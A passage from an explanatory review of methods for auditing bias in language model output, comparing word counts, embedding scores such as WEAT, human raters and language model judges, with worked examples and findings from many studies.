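When Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and people perceived them as more neutral. A phrase count could easily miss this change, because a reply that presents both sides of a debate on the minimum wage may contain "minimum wage" as often as a reply that argues for raising it.

### What AI companies measure

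OpenAI and Anthropic have published evaluations that look at how a model behaves towards users, not which party's phrases it uses.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated evaluation that, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and measured five kinds of bias. OpenAI found little bias when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when they were emotionally charged. The most common problems were models giving personal opinions, covering one side more than the other, or using charged language that escalated the user's own, according to the summary reprinted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. OpenAI reports 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

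A phrase count would catch few of these problems. "I think you're right to be furious" takes the user's side without using a partisan phrase. Partisan phrases may also be common in a balanced summary of a gun debate.

PulseAugur also reports OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This estimate is compatible with the survey of Americans because it is a share of all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in 1,000 were political, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one in ten political responses showed signs of bias.

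Anthropic has reported political bias for each of its models since February 2025 using a method called "Paired Prompts". It checks whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, a model might write a detailed essay in favour of a tax but a short and reluctant one against it. Counting phrases in the two essays would mostly measure the vocabulary each request called for, but the bias is in how much help each side gets. Paired Prompts can also miss some bias, since a model could help both sides equally and still lean left when answering a neutral question.

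These evaluations and Rozado's scores therefore can't confirm or refute one another unless a study applies both to the same text. No published study appears to have scored the same model answers with both partisan phrases and human ratings of slant. Rozado comes closest, since his phrase scores and GPT-4o-mini's labels both cover the policy recommendations. But the phrase scores also include the texts about public figures, and he doesn't report how well the two measures agree across models. He published all the responses and labels, so other researchers could calculate that agreement and ask people to rate a sample of the same texts.

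## Do word embeddings measure bias better than counts?

Every word list misses some relevant language. Wan and colleagues' list of agentic words, for example, missed "unafraid to speak his mind". Word embeddings can reduce this problem. They place words that appear in similar contexts close together, so an auditor can give credit to unlisted words that are near the listed ones.

Word embeddings are slightly better than counts at identifying gendered text. Dhamala and colleagues' embedding scores correlated .91 and .92 with readers' labels, compared with .88 for counting. Embedding scores are less reliable for broader claims about bias, because they still depend on a word list and often fail to predict how a system behaves.

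### From a word list to an embedding score

Three common methods all rely on cosine similarity, which measures how far two words' vectors (their lists of numbers) point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in u and v, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

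The simplest method projects words onto a direction, such as "she" minus "he":

g = vector for "she" − vector for "he"

score of word w = cos(w, g)

Real embeddings use a hundred or more numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "she" is (1, 2) and "he" is (−1, 2), so g is (2, 0). If "actress" is (3, 4), its score is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6. If "king" is (−5, 12), its score is −10 / (13 × 2) = −0.38. "Actress" therefore scores as female and "king" as male, although the auditor listed only "she" and "he". Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who popularised this approach in 2016, used several pairs, including "woman" and "man", and took the direction that best captured the differences between the words in each pair.

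The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares whole groups of words. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced it in 2017, basing it on a psychological test of how quickly people sort words into paired categories. It needs four lists, for example science words (X), arts words (Y), male words (A) and female words (B), and has three steps:

1. For each science or arts word w, calculate s(w), its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words.
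2. Add up s(w) for the science words and subtract the total for the arts words. To test significance, compare the result with those from random divisions of the same words.
3. Calculate the effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two science words have s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The means differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.063, so d is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If every value were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9. A large effect size therefore means that the two lists differ consistently, though every association may be weak.

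The third method scores a text by its similarity to the average of a lexicon's words. Justin Garten and colleagues described it in 2018:

c = average vector of the words in the lexicon

t = average vector of the words in the text

score = cos(t, c)

Averaging a text's word embeddings gives almost every text a score, including short headlines and messages that contain no listed word. But words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts. "Confident" and "insecure" both describe how people feel about themselves, so their vectors may be close together, and a letter that calls someone insecure could score as agentic. A word count would not count "insecure" as agentic. Averaging also ignores word order, so "not" changes the score very little.

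### Testing a model or scoring its text

Researchers use embeddings in two ways. The first is to test the embedding itself, for example by running WEAT on a model's vectors to see whether the model associates science with men. Social scientists often do this with a new embedding that they train on a collection of texts, to learn about the people who wrote them. The second is to score text with a ready-made embedding, as an auditor might do with letters written by a chatbot.

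A stereotype in a word embedding is a finding when a researcher is testing the embedding, but a source of error when an auditor uses the embedding to score letters. For example, a gender association that places "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he" will give a male nurse's letter a more female score because of his occupation.

Bias in a model's vectors is also weak evidence of bias in its writing. In *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) point out that the effect of embedding patterns on generated text is often hard to predict. They know of no strong evidence that bias passes reliably from one layer of a model to another, so they restrict their review to tests of what models output.

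### How seed words change the result

All three methods start from seed words, the words researchers choose to stand for a concept. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and traced where the sets came from. Some papers took their seed words from more than one source.

| Source of the seed words | Papers |
|---|---|
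| The texts under study | 7 |
| Earlier papers on bias measurement | 7 |
| Social science research | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and existing lexicons | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Census and other population data | 2 |

Some word sets already contain part of the association they are meant to test. One set for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it will lie closer to female words however the texts describe housework. A set for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and a set for unpleasantness includes "poverty" and "cancer".

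A poorly chosen word in a word list can distort an embedding score more than a count. If "cancer" is on a list of unpleasant words, it raises the count only when it appears in the text. In an embedding score, it shifts the average of the whole list towards illness, so "hospital" and "chemotherapy" may also score as unpleasant.

To see how much the choice of seeds matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on Goodreads book reviews and measured how close six published sets of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. The six sets gave similar results for reviews of romances but very different ones for reviews of history and biography, so a researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could get a different answer with a different set. Part of the spread arises because one set consists of stereotypically female jobs, such as "nanny" and "hairdresser", and there is no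 reason to expect these to behave like "she" and "woman".

How researchers pair the words can also matter. With Bolukbasi's original pairs, one direction captured far more of the differences than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "man" no longer went with "woman", no single direction stood out. But with words for social class, the main direction explained more of the variation after shuffling than it had with sensible pairs such as "richest" and "poorest".

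Overlapping word sets are also a problem. In one pair of surname lists, one for Black Americans and one for White Americans, both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson". On a scale where 1 means an embedding puts two sets at opposite ends of its vocabulary, these lists scored 0.05, while career and family words scored 0.93. HELM's surname lists have a similar weakness.

Antoniak and Mimno did not publish their code, so *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt their study from scratch. It confirmed that different female seed sets give different results and that shuffling the pairs changes the main direction. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that the more similar two seed sets are, the less well a single direction captures the difference between them. The reproduction found the same pattern in Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, but little or none in the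 two sets of Goodreads reviews. Both studies used the same texts and seed sets, so the reproduction mainly checks the calculations. Neither study tested text written by chatbots.

### Do embedding scores predict what a system does?

Many researchers have tried to make language systems fairer by removing bias from their embeddings. This makes sense only if lowering an embedding's bias score makes the system behave more fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

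They trained two types of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and used them to build systems for two tasks. The first was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a biased system may miss this more often than it would with "he". The second was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers altered the embeddings to raise or lower their WEAT scores, retrained the systems, and checked whether performance gaps between groups changed with the scores. They repeated this across hundreds of trained models.

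| Task | Relationship with WEAT |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate positive correlation for word2vec, none for fastText |
| Hate speech and gender, English | None overall |
| Hate speech and gender, Spanish | No positive correlation, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |
| Hate speech and migrants, Spanish | No consistent pattern |

The English hate-speech result obscures two opposite correlations between WEAT and the share of hateful tweets that the systems caught. The correlation was moderately positive when the researchers altered finished embeddings and moderately negative when they altered the training text. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from a lower WEAT score which way the system's behaviour had changed.

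The two kinds of test may have measured different biases. WEAT's standard lists cover associations such as men with maths and women with art, while the pronoun task is about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the test data, such as the stereotypically male and female jobs in the pronoun task's sentences. WEAT then had moderate to high correlations with some measures of system bias and little or no correlation with others. Mismatched lists may explain some of the earlier failures, but matching the lists doesn't make WEAT dependable.

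*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports a similar result for 19 models that give a word different vectors in different sentences. Bias scores for the vectors did not necessarily correlate with bias in applications, even after the researchers corrected for mismatched measures and noisy test data.

These studies are good evidence against using WEAT in place of testing the system itself. They provide much less evidence about using an embedding to score text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that all their systems classified text rather than generated it, and no one compared an embedding score of a text with readers' judgements.

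### Do embedding scores agree with one another?

To apply WEAT to models such as BERT, researchers usually put each word into a supposedly neutral sentence, such as "This is the ___". *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the choice of sentence affects the measured bias. The researchers drew 20 random samples of stereotypically male and female jobs, measured BERT's gender bias on each sample with each sentence, and correlated the results across sentences. They did this with BERT's vector for the whole sentence, then with its vector for the word alone.

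| Sentences compared | Whole-sentence vector | Word vector |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" | .55 | .97 |
| "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" | −.33 | .83 |
| "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" | −.07 | .47 |
| "There is the ___" and "The ___ is here" | −.17 | .06 |

If the sentences were neutral, all these correlations would be close to 1. Using the word's own vector made the results much more consistent, but "There is the ___" and "The ___ is here" still gave almost unrelated scores. With 20 samples, a correlation weaker than about .44 could easily be chance, so the negative values don't show that two sentences give opposite results.

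Delobelle and colleagues also compared complete bias metrics across five models. One metric, which measures how much better a system recognises people's occupations from men's biographies than from women's, correlated −.74 with SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentences. The researchers say a negative correlation is expected because higher scores on the biography test mean more bias, but higher SEAT scores normally mean more bias too. Taken at face value, the models that looked more biased on one test tended to look less biased on the other. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about ±.88 to be statistically significant, so this comparison is weak evidence. Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding embedding-based metrics and testing models on real tasks. Their results for the neutral sentences support this advice better than the five-model comparison.

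### Rare names look unpleasant

An embedding score can also correlate with a real outcome for the wrong reason. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding on tweets from all the areas, then made a copy for each area and continued training it on 500,000 tweets from that area. For each copy, they used WEAT to measure whether distinctively Black names lay closer to unpleasant words than distinctively White names did. They compared the results with surveys, tests of implicit bias and data on segregation.

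The table shows how strongly WEAT was related to each outcome before and after the researchers controlled for other factors. The social controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Outcome | No controls | Social controls | Frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .23 | .22 | .06 |
| Explicit bias | .23 | .14 | .10 |
| Racial resentment | −.19 | −.10 | −.05 |
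| Opposition to affirmative action | −.23 | −.18 | −.08 |
| Residential segregation | −.19 | −.12 | −.12 |

With the social controls, all five relationships were statistically significant, but three had the wrong sign. For example, areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias according to WEAT. When van Loon and colleagues controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, none of the five relationships remained significant.

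Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words. In areas where few Black Americans live, people tweet distinctively Black names less often, so WEAT scores show more anti-Black bias regardless of what people write about those names.

The evidence for this explanation is good, with two reservations. Even the largest original correlation, .23, accounts for only about 5% of the variation between areas, so there was little to explain. The relationship with segregation also stayed at −.12, the same as with the social controls, so name frequency may not explain all of it.

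Counting avoids the error that differences in name frequency can cause in embedding comparisons. If an auditor counts positive words in texts about a person, "wonderful" adds one match whether the person's name is common or rare. An auditor who compares names with an embedding should choose names that are about equally common in the embedding's training text, or control for the difference.

### The Proxy Presumption

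According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), researchers have not agreed on what evidence a bias measure needs. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for measures based on embeddings. Its title refers to the habit of treating a geometric property, usually cosine similarity, as a measure of a social concept without checking that it is one.

They divide the content of a text into the construct, *c*, and everything else, *z*, such as topic, style and length. Even if an embedding kept the two perfectly separate, the cosine similarity of two texts would mix them:

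cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

Suppose an auditor wants to measure respect, and each text's vector has a respect component of length 1 and a topic component of length 3. A respectful text and a contemptuous one on the same topic have a cosine similarity of (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.8. Two equally respectful texts on unrelated topics have a similarity of (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1. If the auditor scored replies by their similarity to a respectful example about health, a contemptuous reply about health would score far higher than a respectful reply about careers.

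Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that learning from text alone can't guarantee a separate dimension for the construct. Under their assumptions, a model whose dimensions each mix respect with topic can fit the texts exactly as well as a model that keeps them apart, so researchers can't use fit to choose between them. This argument applies only to learning without any information about the construct. Seed words provide some of that information, so the argument doesn't prove that WEAT or a lexicon average must fail, but researchers still have to check whether these methods separate respect from topic.

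The Construct Validity Protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list the things that might be confused with it, and collect texts that clearly express it, clearly don't, or are borderline. Next, they design the measure to reduce that confusion, for example by replacing names with placeholders. One proposal, Counterfactual Neutralization, has a language model rewrite each text to remove the construct but keep the topic. Researchers then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. Finally, they report the evidence on five "validity cards".

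| Card | What the researchers check |
|---|---|
| Stability | Whether scores stay similar after small changes, such as switching to a similar embedding |
| Convergent validity | Whether scores agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | How well topic, style and length predict the score, and whether the score adds anything beyond them |
| Known groups (optional) | Whether scores separate texts that clearly express the construct from texts that clearly don't |
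| Predictive validity | Whether scores relate to later outcomes in the expected direction |

These checks would suit a word count just as well.

The paper offers two kinds of evidence that researchers need such a protocol. The first is a review of 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text. Eleven reported solid evidence of reliability, but only one did so for convergent validity, one for predictive validity and none for discriminant validity. These figures are weaker evidence about embeddings than the paper's argument suggests, because some of the 17 papers mainly present hand-labelled text, such as a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion. Li and colleagues recommend that future reviews use independent coders and report their agreement, which their own review does not do.

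The second is a worked example that applies two of the five cards. Li and colleagues used sentence embeddings to estimate the probability that a Reddit comment expresses gratitude, and compared the estimates with human labels. To test stability, they varied the embedding model, the way they combined its vectors, and the formatting of the text. Estimates from the eight versions agreed well, with a reliability of .85 out of 1.

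For the discriminant card, Li and colleagues tried to predict the gratitude score from other features of the comments. Length and style explained about 2% of its variation, while topic explained 78%. They treat this as a sign that the score is confounded with topic. But they derived their topic features from word frequencies, and people usually express gratitude by writing "thanks". Those features probably capture gratitude itself, so the 78% doesn't show that the score measures the wrong thing.

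The example also doesn't test the measures the paper criticises most, because the gratitude score is a predicted probability rather than a cosine similarity. It doesn't test Counterfactual Neutralization either.

The study includes a small comparison between embeddings and words. Using only the topic, length and style features, the researchers could rank a grateful comment above another comment 96.6% of the time. Adding the embedding score raised this to 98.3%, so the embedding picked up some gratitude that the other features missed. They don't report how well a count of "thank" and "thanks" would have done. An auditor can make that comparison by predicting readers' ratings from the word count alone, then checking on new texts whether adding the embedding score improves the prediction.

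## Are human raters and language model judges a sounder measure?

When auditors doubt a word count or an embedding score, they usually compare it with readers' ratings. Collecting ratings is slow, so many researchers now prompt a language model (a "language model judge") to rate the texts instead. Both people and model judges tend to be better than word lists at capturing how a text comes across. But people can agree for bad reasons or have good reasons to disagree, and a model judge's scores can be very consistent yet measure the wrong thing.

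### How to read agreement between raters

The share of texts on which two raters agree is easy to understand, but it can mislead when raters are looking for something rare. If few replies are disrespectful, two people who barely read them and call almost everything respectful will agree almost every time. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

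Suppose two raters disagree on 10% of texts. If half of their labels are positive, they would disagree on 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. If only a tenth of their labels are positive, they would disagree on 18% by chance, and alpha falls to 0.44.

Real tasks differ this much too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 published political science studies. They agreed on 88% of the labels for fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73, and on 90% of those for commercial issues, where positive cases were rare and alpha was 0.37. They had only 100 texts per task, so changing one label could move alpha a lot.

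Percent agreement can also be lower where alpha is higher. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people labelled how research papers describe their human raters. They agreed with one another 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them less often (74.8%), but with a slightly higher alpha (0.602).

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, points out that correlation measures association, not exact agreement. A judge that scores every text two points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Like a word list's errors, this error distorts a gap between groups only if its size differs between them.

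None of these statistics shows that the raters are right. If they all share a prejudice, it will raise their agreement.

### Why careful raters disagree

Unclear instructions are a common cause of disagreement between raters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean did the labelling themselves, without discussing difficult cases. They agreed on whether a text used "emotive rhetoric" 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. On another task, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

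Some constructs are also more open to interpretation. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people sorted evaluative language into types. Alpha for one type ranged from −0.02 to 0.45 depending on the subject of the text. Average agreement was lowest for "judgement", which usually covers evaluations of people and their behaviour. Bias auditors are often interested in this kind of language.

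Raters' abilities and moods also affect their answers. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* reports a study in which 571 untrained people each labelled 12 texts for resilience, empathy or positive and negative tone. They matched trained coders 66% of the time. People who scored higher on an emotional intelligence questionnaire did better on tone but worse on empathy. They seem to have mistaken apologies and thanks for empathy, which a word list containing "sorry" and "grateful" would also do. People in a better mood matched the trained coders less often on both resilience and empathy.

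### Hiding the group's name

Auditors can keep raters' prejudices about a group out of the ratings by replacing its name with a placeholder, as Sheng and colleagues did with "XYZ", but raters then can't recognise stereotypes about the group. For example, "The XYZ family moved in, and to everyone's surprise the street stayed quiet" is mildly rude whoever it describes, but much worse if XYZ stands for an ethnic group that people stereotype as noisy.

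An auditor can ask some raters to judge the text with the name hidden and others with the name shown. A difference between the two sets of ratings could come from the raters' prejudice or from their knowledge of a stereotype. The auditor can't tell which from the ratings alone, but the raters' written reasons may help.

Sometimes raters disagree because they belong to different groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that a judge can match the average rating and still differ from every group of raters. Suppose the people a joke is about rate its offensiveness 5 out of 5, and everyone else rates it 1. If the first group makes up a fifth of the raters, the average is 1.8, which matches neither group's rating, and the majority label is "not offensive". Adding more raters from the same population wouldn't change either result. An auditor who wants to know whether the joke insults the people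 it describes should report their ratings separately, but has more reason to use the average if the question is how the joke comes across to the general public.

### Model judges compared with word lists

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues tested three GPT models on 47,925 human-labelled texts from 15 datasets in 12 languages (*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, 2024). They asked the models short questions, such as how negative or positive a headline is on a scale from 1 to 7.

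The best-known result comes from a comparison with two English word lists, LIWC for sentiment and the NRC Emotion Lexicon for the four emotions. The researchers correlated each method's scores with human ratings.

| Construct | GPT-4 Turbo | Word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | .77 | .30 |
| Anger | .64 | .22 |
| Fear | .59 | .29 |
| Joy | .70 | .30 |
| Sadness | .64 | .30 |

The abstract gives these ranges as 0.59 to 0.77 for GPT and 0.20 to 0.30 for dictionaries. The gap is large even though the word lists had a rule that reversed any emotion word within three words after a negation. But these correlations come from only 213 news headlines, not all 47,925 texts. Headlines are a hard test for a word list, as they were in the Dutch news studies. The other texts were tweets and Reddit comments, so all the material was short and written by people. A chatbot's 300-word reply gives a word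 list more relevant words to match, but also more irrelevant ones.

GPT did less well on some of the constructs that matter most to auditors. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.75 for detecting offensive English tweets, compared with 0.83 for a specialised model from 2019. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score was only 0.14 for detecting comments that express the moral value of purity, although its accuracy was at least 90% for each moral value. Most comments didn't express these values, so a model could be accurate mainly by answering "no".

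*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compares methods on three other kinds of human-written text. Its main measure is AUC, the probability, given here as a percentage, that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100.

| Construct and texts | Word list | BERT, trained on labelled examples | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
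| Resilience in tweets | 71.6 | 98.6 | 94.9 |
| Empathy in company earnings calls | 67.1 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Positive or negative tone in financial news | 71.6 | 99.9 | over 99.99 |

Even a word list made for the subject can do much worse than a model, as Loughran and McDonald's list did on financial news. GPT-4o might have scored near-perfectly on news because it had seen the labelled examples in training, but the researchers got similar results with a newer dataset.

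GPT-4o's AUC for empathy was 94.4, but its precision was low. The published error rates imply that only about 12 of the 726 test sentences were empathetic. At the cut-off the researchers chose, GPT-4o flagged about 14 sentences, of which four were empathetic, and it missed the other eight empathetic sentences. Its precision was therefore 29%, about the same as LIWC's on the cancer patients' writing. An auditor who counts flagged replies needs to know precision at the cut-off as well as AUC.

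The study also compared how often each method gave a positive label, such as "anxious", to texts by men and women and by white and non-white writers. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. LIWC's ratios differed from 1 by an average of 0.12 for sex and 0.15 for race, while GPT-4o's differed by 0.05 and 0.09. The researchers call GPT-4o the fairest method, but if one group really is more anxious, an accurate method should give unequal rates. Equal error rates would be better evidence of fairness. The study also compared texts by different groups, whereas an auditor often needs to compare texts about them.

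### Newer models

Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. On the other seven tasks, alpha averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same 12 models.

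People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. On the first seven tasks, the models matched the third coder's label 89% of the time on average when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a person often reflects an ambiguous text or rule rather than a mistake by the model, and they see little reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. Crowd workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did, which matters because many tests of bias metrics, including those for BOLD, relied on crowd workers.

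This is strong evidence that recent models can apply written rules about topics such as taxes and negative campaigning. But the comparison was fairly easy for the models, because a trained team that had practised together would probably have agreed more. The comparison also doesn't show that models make the same errors for every group a text might be about.

Language models sometimes agree with one another less than people do. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested models on identifying descriptions of people singing or moving in time with one another. Average kappa was 0.23 between models and 0.57 between people.

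Model judges can also appear to outperform experts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated how far replies endorsed the user's view, and their agreement with each other reached a kappa of only 0.40. Two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The researchers warn against concluding that the judges were better, because averaging removes some of each expert's random error. If kappa behaves like a correlation, a third expert as good as the first two would reach about 0.48 with their average, so averaging would explain only part of the difference. But the confidence interval for the experts' agreement ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the study was too small to show whether the judges were better.

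### Consistent scores can measure the wrong thing

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied companies, public authorities and others who took part in a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. For 348 participants, they had both a written submission and survey answers about safety, rights and explainability. They had the model Qwen3.5 rate each submission five times on the same three subjects.

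The five sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996. But their correlations with the participants' own survey answers were only .03 for safety, .18 for rights and .10 for explainability. The rights score correlated almost as strongly with survey answers about explainability (.16) as with those about rights, so discriminant validity was poor too.

The mismatch also differed by group. On a standardised scale, business associations' submissions scored 1.0 higher than their survey answers, while public authorities' submissions scored 0.7 lower. Using the text scores to estimate survey answers would get the gap between these groups wrong by 1.7.

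Qwen may still have read the submissions correctly, because it was asked whether a text talks about safety risks, while survey participants were asked how concerned they were. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, since people may answer a private survey differently from how they write to a regulator. If human readers had rated the submissions and also failed to predict the survey answers, the likely explanation would be that the texts lacked the information, but the study has no such ratings. It does show that researchers can't find out what a judge's ratings measure by repeating them.

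Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, found a similar problem using about 10,000 surveys of baseball fans. The fans rated their day at the game from 0 to 10 and described it in their own words. GPT models then predicted the ratings from the descriptions alone.

The predictions were within one point of the fan's rating 61% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. Guessing 9 for every fan would have done about as well, at 65%. But the models ranked the fans well, with a correlation of .82 between predicted and actual ratings.

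Their mistakes were mostly underestimates, including 86% of the misses of two points or more in the best run. One fan praised an exciting win, described a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor, and gave the day an 8, but GPT-4.1 predicted 4. Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that sells text analysis, offer two explanations. Fans may write about incidents that hardly affect their overall opinion, and models may have learned from online reviews to associate complaints with low ratings. Telling the model not to penalise small complaints too heavily helped by only about two percentage points.

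A judge with this error would rate one group of customers as less satisfied just because they were more likely to mention queues and parking. Counting negative words would probably produce the same error, so agreement between the two measures wouldn't show that the gap in satisfaction was real.

### Biases of model judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between scores for texts that differ only in features irrelevant to their meaning. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists length, politeness, references to authorities and cues about a person's identity among these features. A judge that mistakes politeness for quality could miss condescension, as VADER does. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that such biases remain common even in strong judges.

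*Same Sentence, Different Construct* provides some direct evidence that judges treat groups differently. Two models missed more hate speech when otherwise identical sentences were about women.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) instead tested labels describing a text's author. Six judges chose the better of two answers or stories, with labels saying, for example, that a man wrote the first and a woman the second. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much the first text's win rate changed.

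Swapping gender or ethnicity changed this rate by at most eight percentage points, in no consistent direction. Other labels had much larger effects. Qwen3 chose the first story 74 points more often when its author was labeled educated and the other author uneducated than when the labels were reversed. The results for gender and ethnicity are reassuring, but each test used only 100 pairs and could have missed the two- or three-point differences that bias audits often report. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are also no longer current.

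Language model judges may also favour their own writing. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test for this self-preference, but they cite studies by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues that found it. It matters most when an auditor compares models, because the judge may be one of those models or closely related to one. If an auditor compares two groups within one model's output, the self-preference should mostly cancel out, unless the model departs further from its usual style for one group, for example by imitating a dialect.

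*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for bias using a multiple-choice test, a trained sentiment classifier and a language model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the five models. The three rankings differed widely. For gender bias, the judge ranked Flan-T5-XL first and the sentiment classifier ranked it last. With five models and no human ratings, the study can't show which method was right.

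One pair of answers raises doubts about the judge. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan replied, "They are competitive", and the judge gave it 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A Llama model attributed the obsession to a mix of historical, social, cultural and psychological factors. The judge gave this answer 5, which counted as biased. It may have done so because the answer repeated the word "obsession" from the question, which would mean that it reacted to a single word much as a lexicon does.

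An auditor's assumptions can also enter through the prompt. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which of two equally qualified candidates a model had favoured. In the prompt, the researchers identified the candidate from a privileged group and stated that any difference in outcome came from demographics alone. They knew this wasn't strictly true, because the order of the candidates also affected the results, and they acknowledge that it could prime the judge. The risk is limited here because the judge only had to record which candidate was favoured, but it would be greater if the judge had to decide whether a compliment was condescending.

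### Cost, transparency and repeatability

| | Word count | Model judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of scoring 3,000 short texts | Almost nothing | $3.35 with GPT-4o | About $300 |
| Transparency | Anyone can see which words produced the score | Anyone can read a published prompt, but not why the model gave a score | Raters can explain their answers, but may not notice what influenced them |
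| Repeating the audit later | Same score from the same list and software | Scores can change with a new model | New raters will give somewhat different answers |
| Likely sources of unequal error | Topic, dialect and words with several meanings | Identity cues, writing style and the wording of the prompt | Raters' prejudices, backgrounds and moods |

The two prices come from *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*. At those rates, scoring a million replies would cost about $1,100 with a model and $100,000 with people. But the model's price leaves out the cost of the labels needed to check its scores. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, Bunt, Goddard and colleagues labelled 1,500 texts by hand for each of three tasks. They used a third of the texts to develop prompts for GPT-4o and the rest to test the final versions. They conclude that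 a model can be a valid coder, but only if researchers do this kind of development and testing.

Marioriyad and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on a judge's explanations of its verdicts, even though they seem more transparent than a percentage. Claude 3 Haiku's choice between stories shifted by 71 points depending on which one was labeled as recent, but the date never appeared in its explanations.

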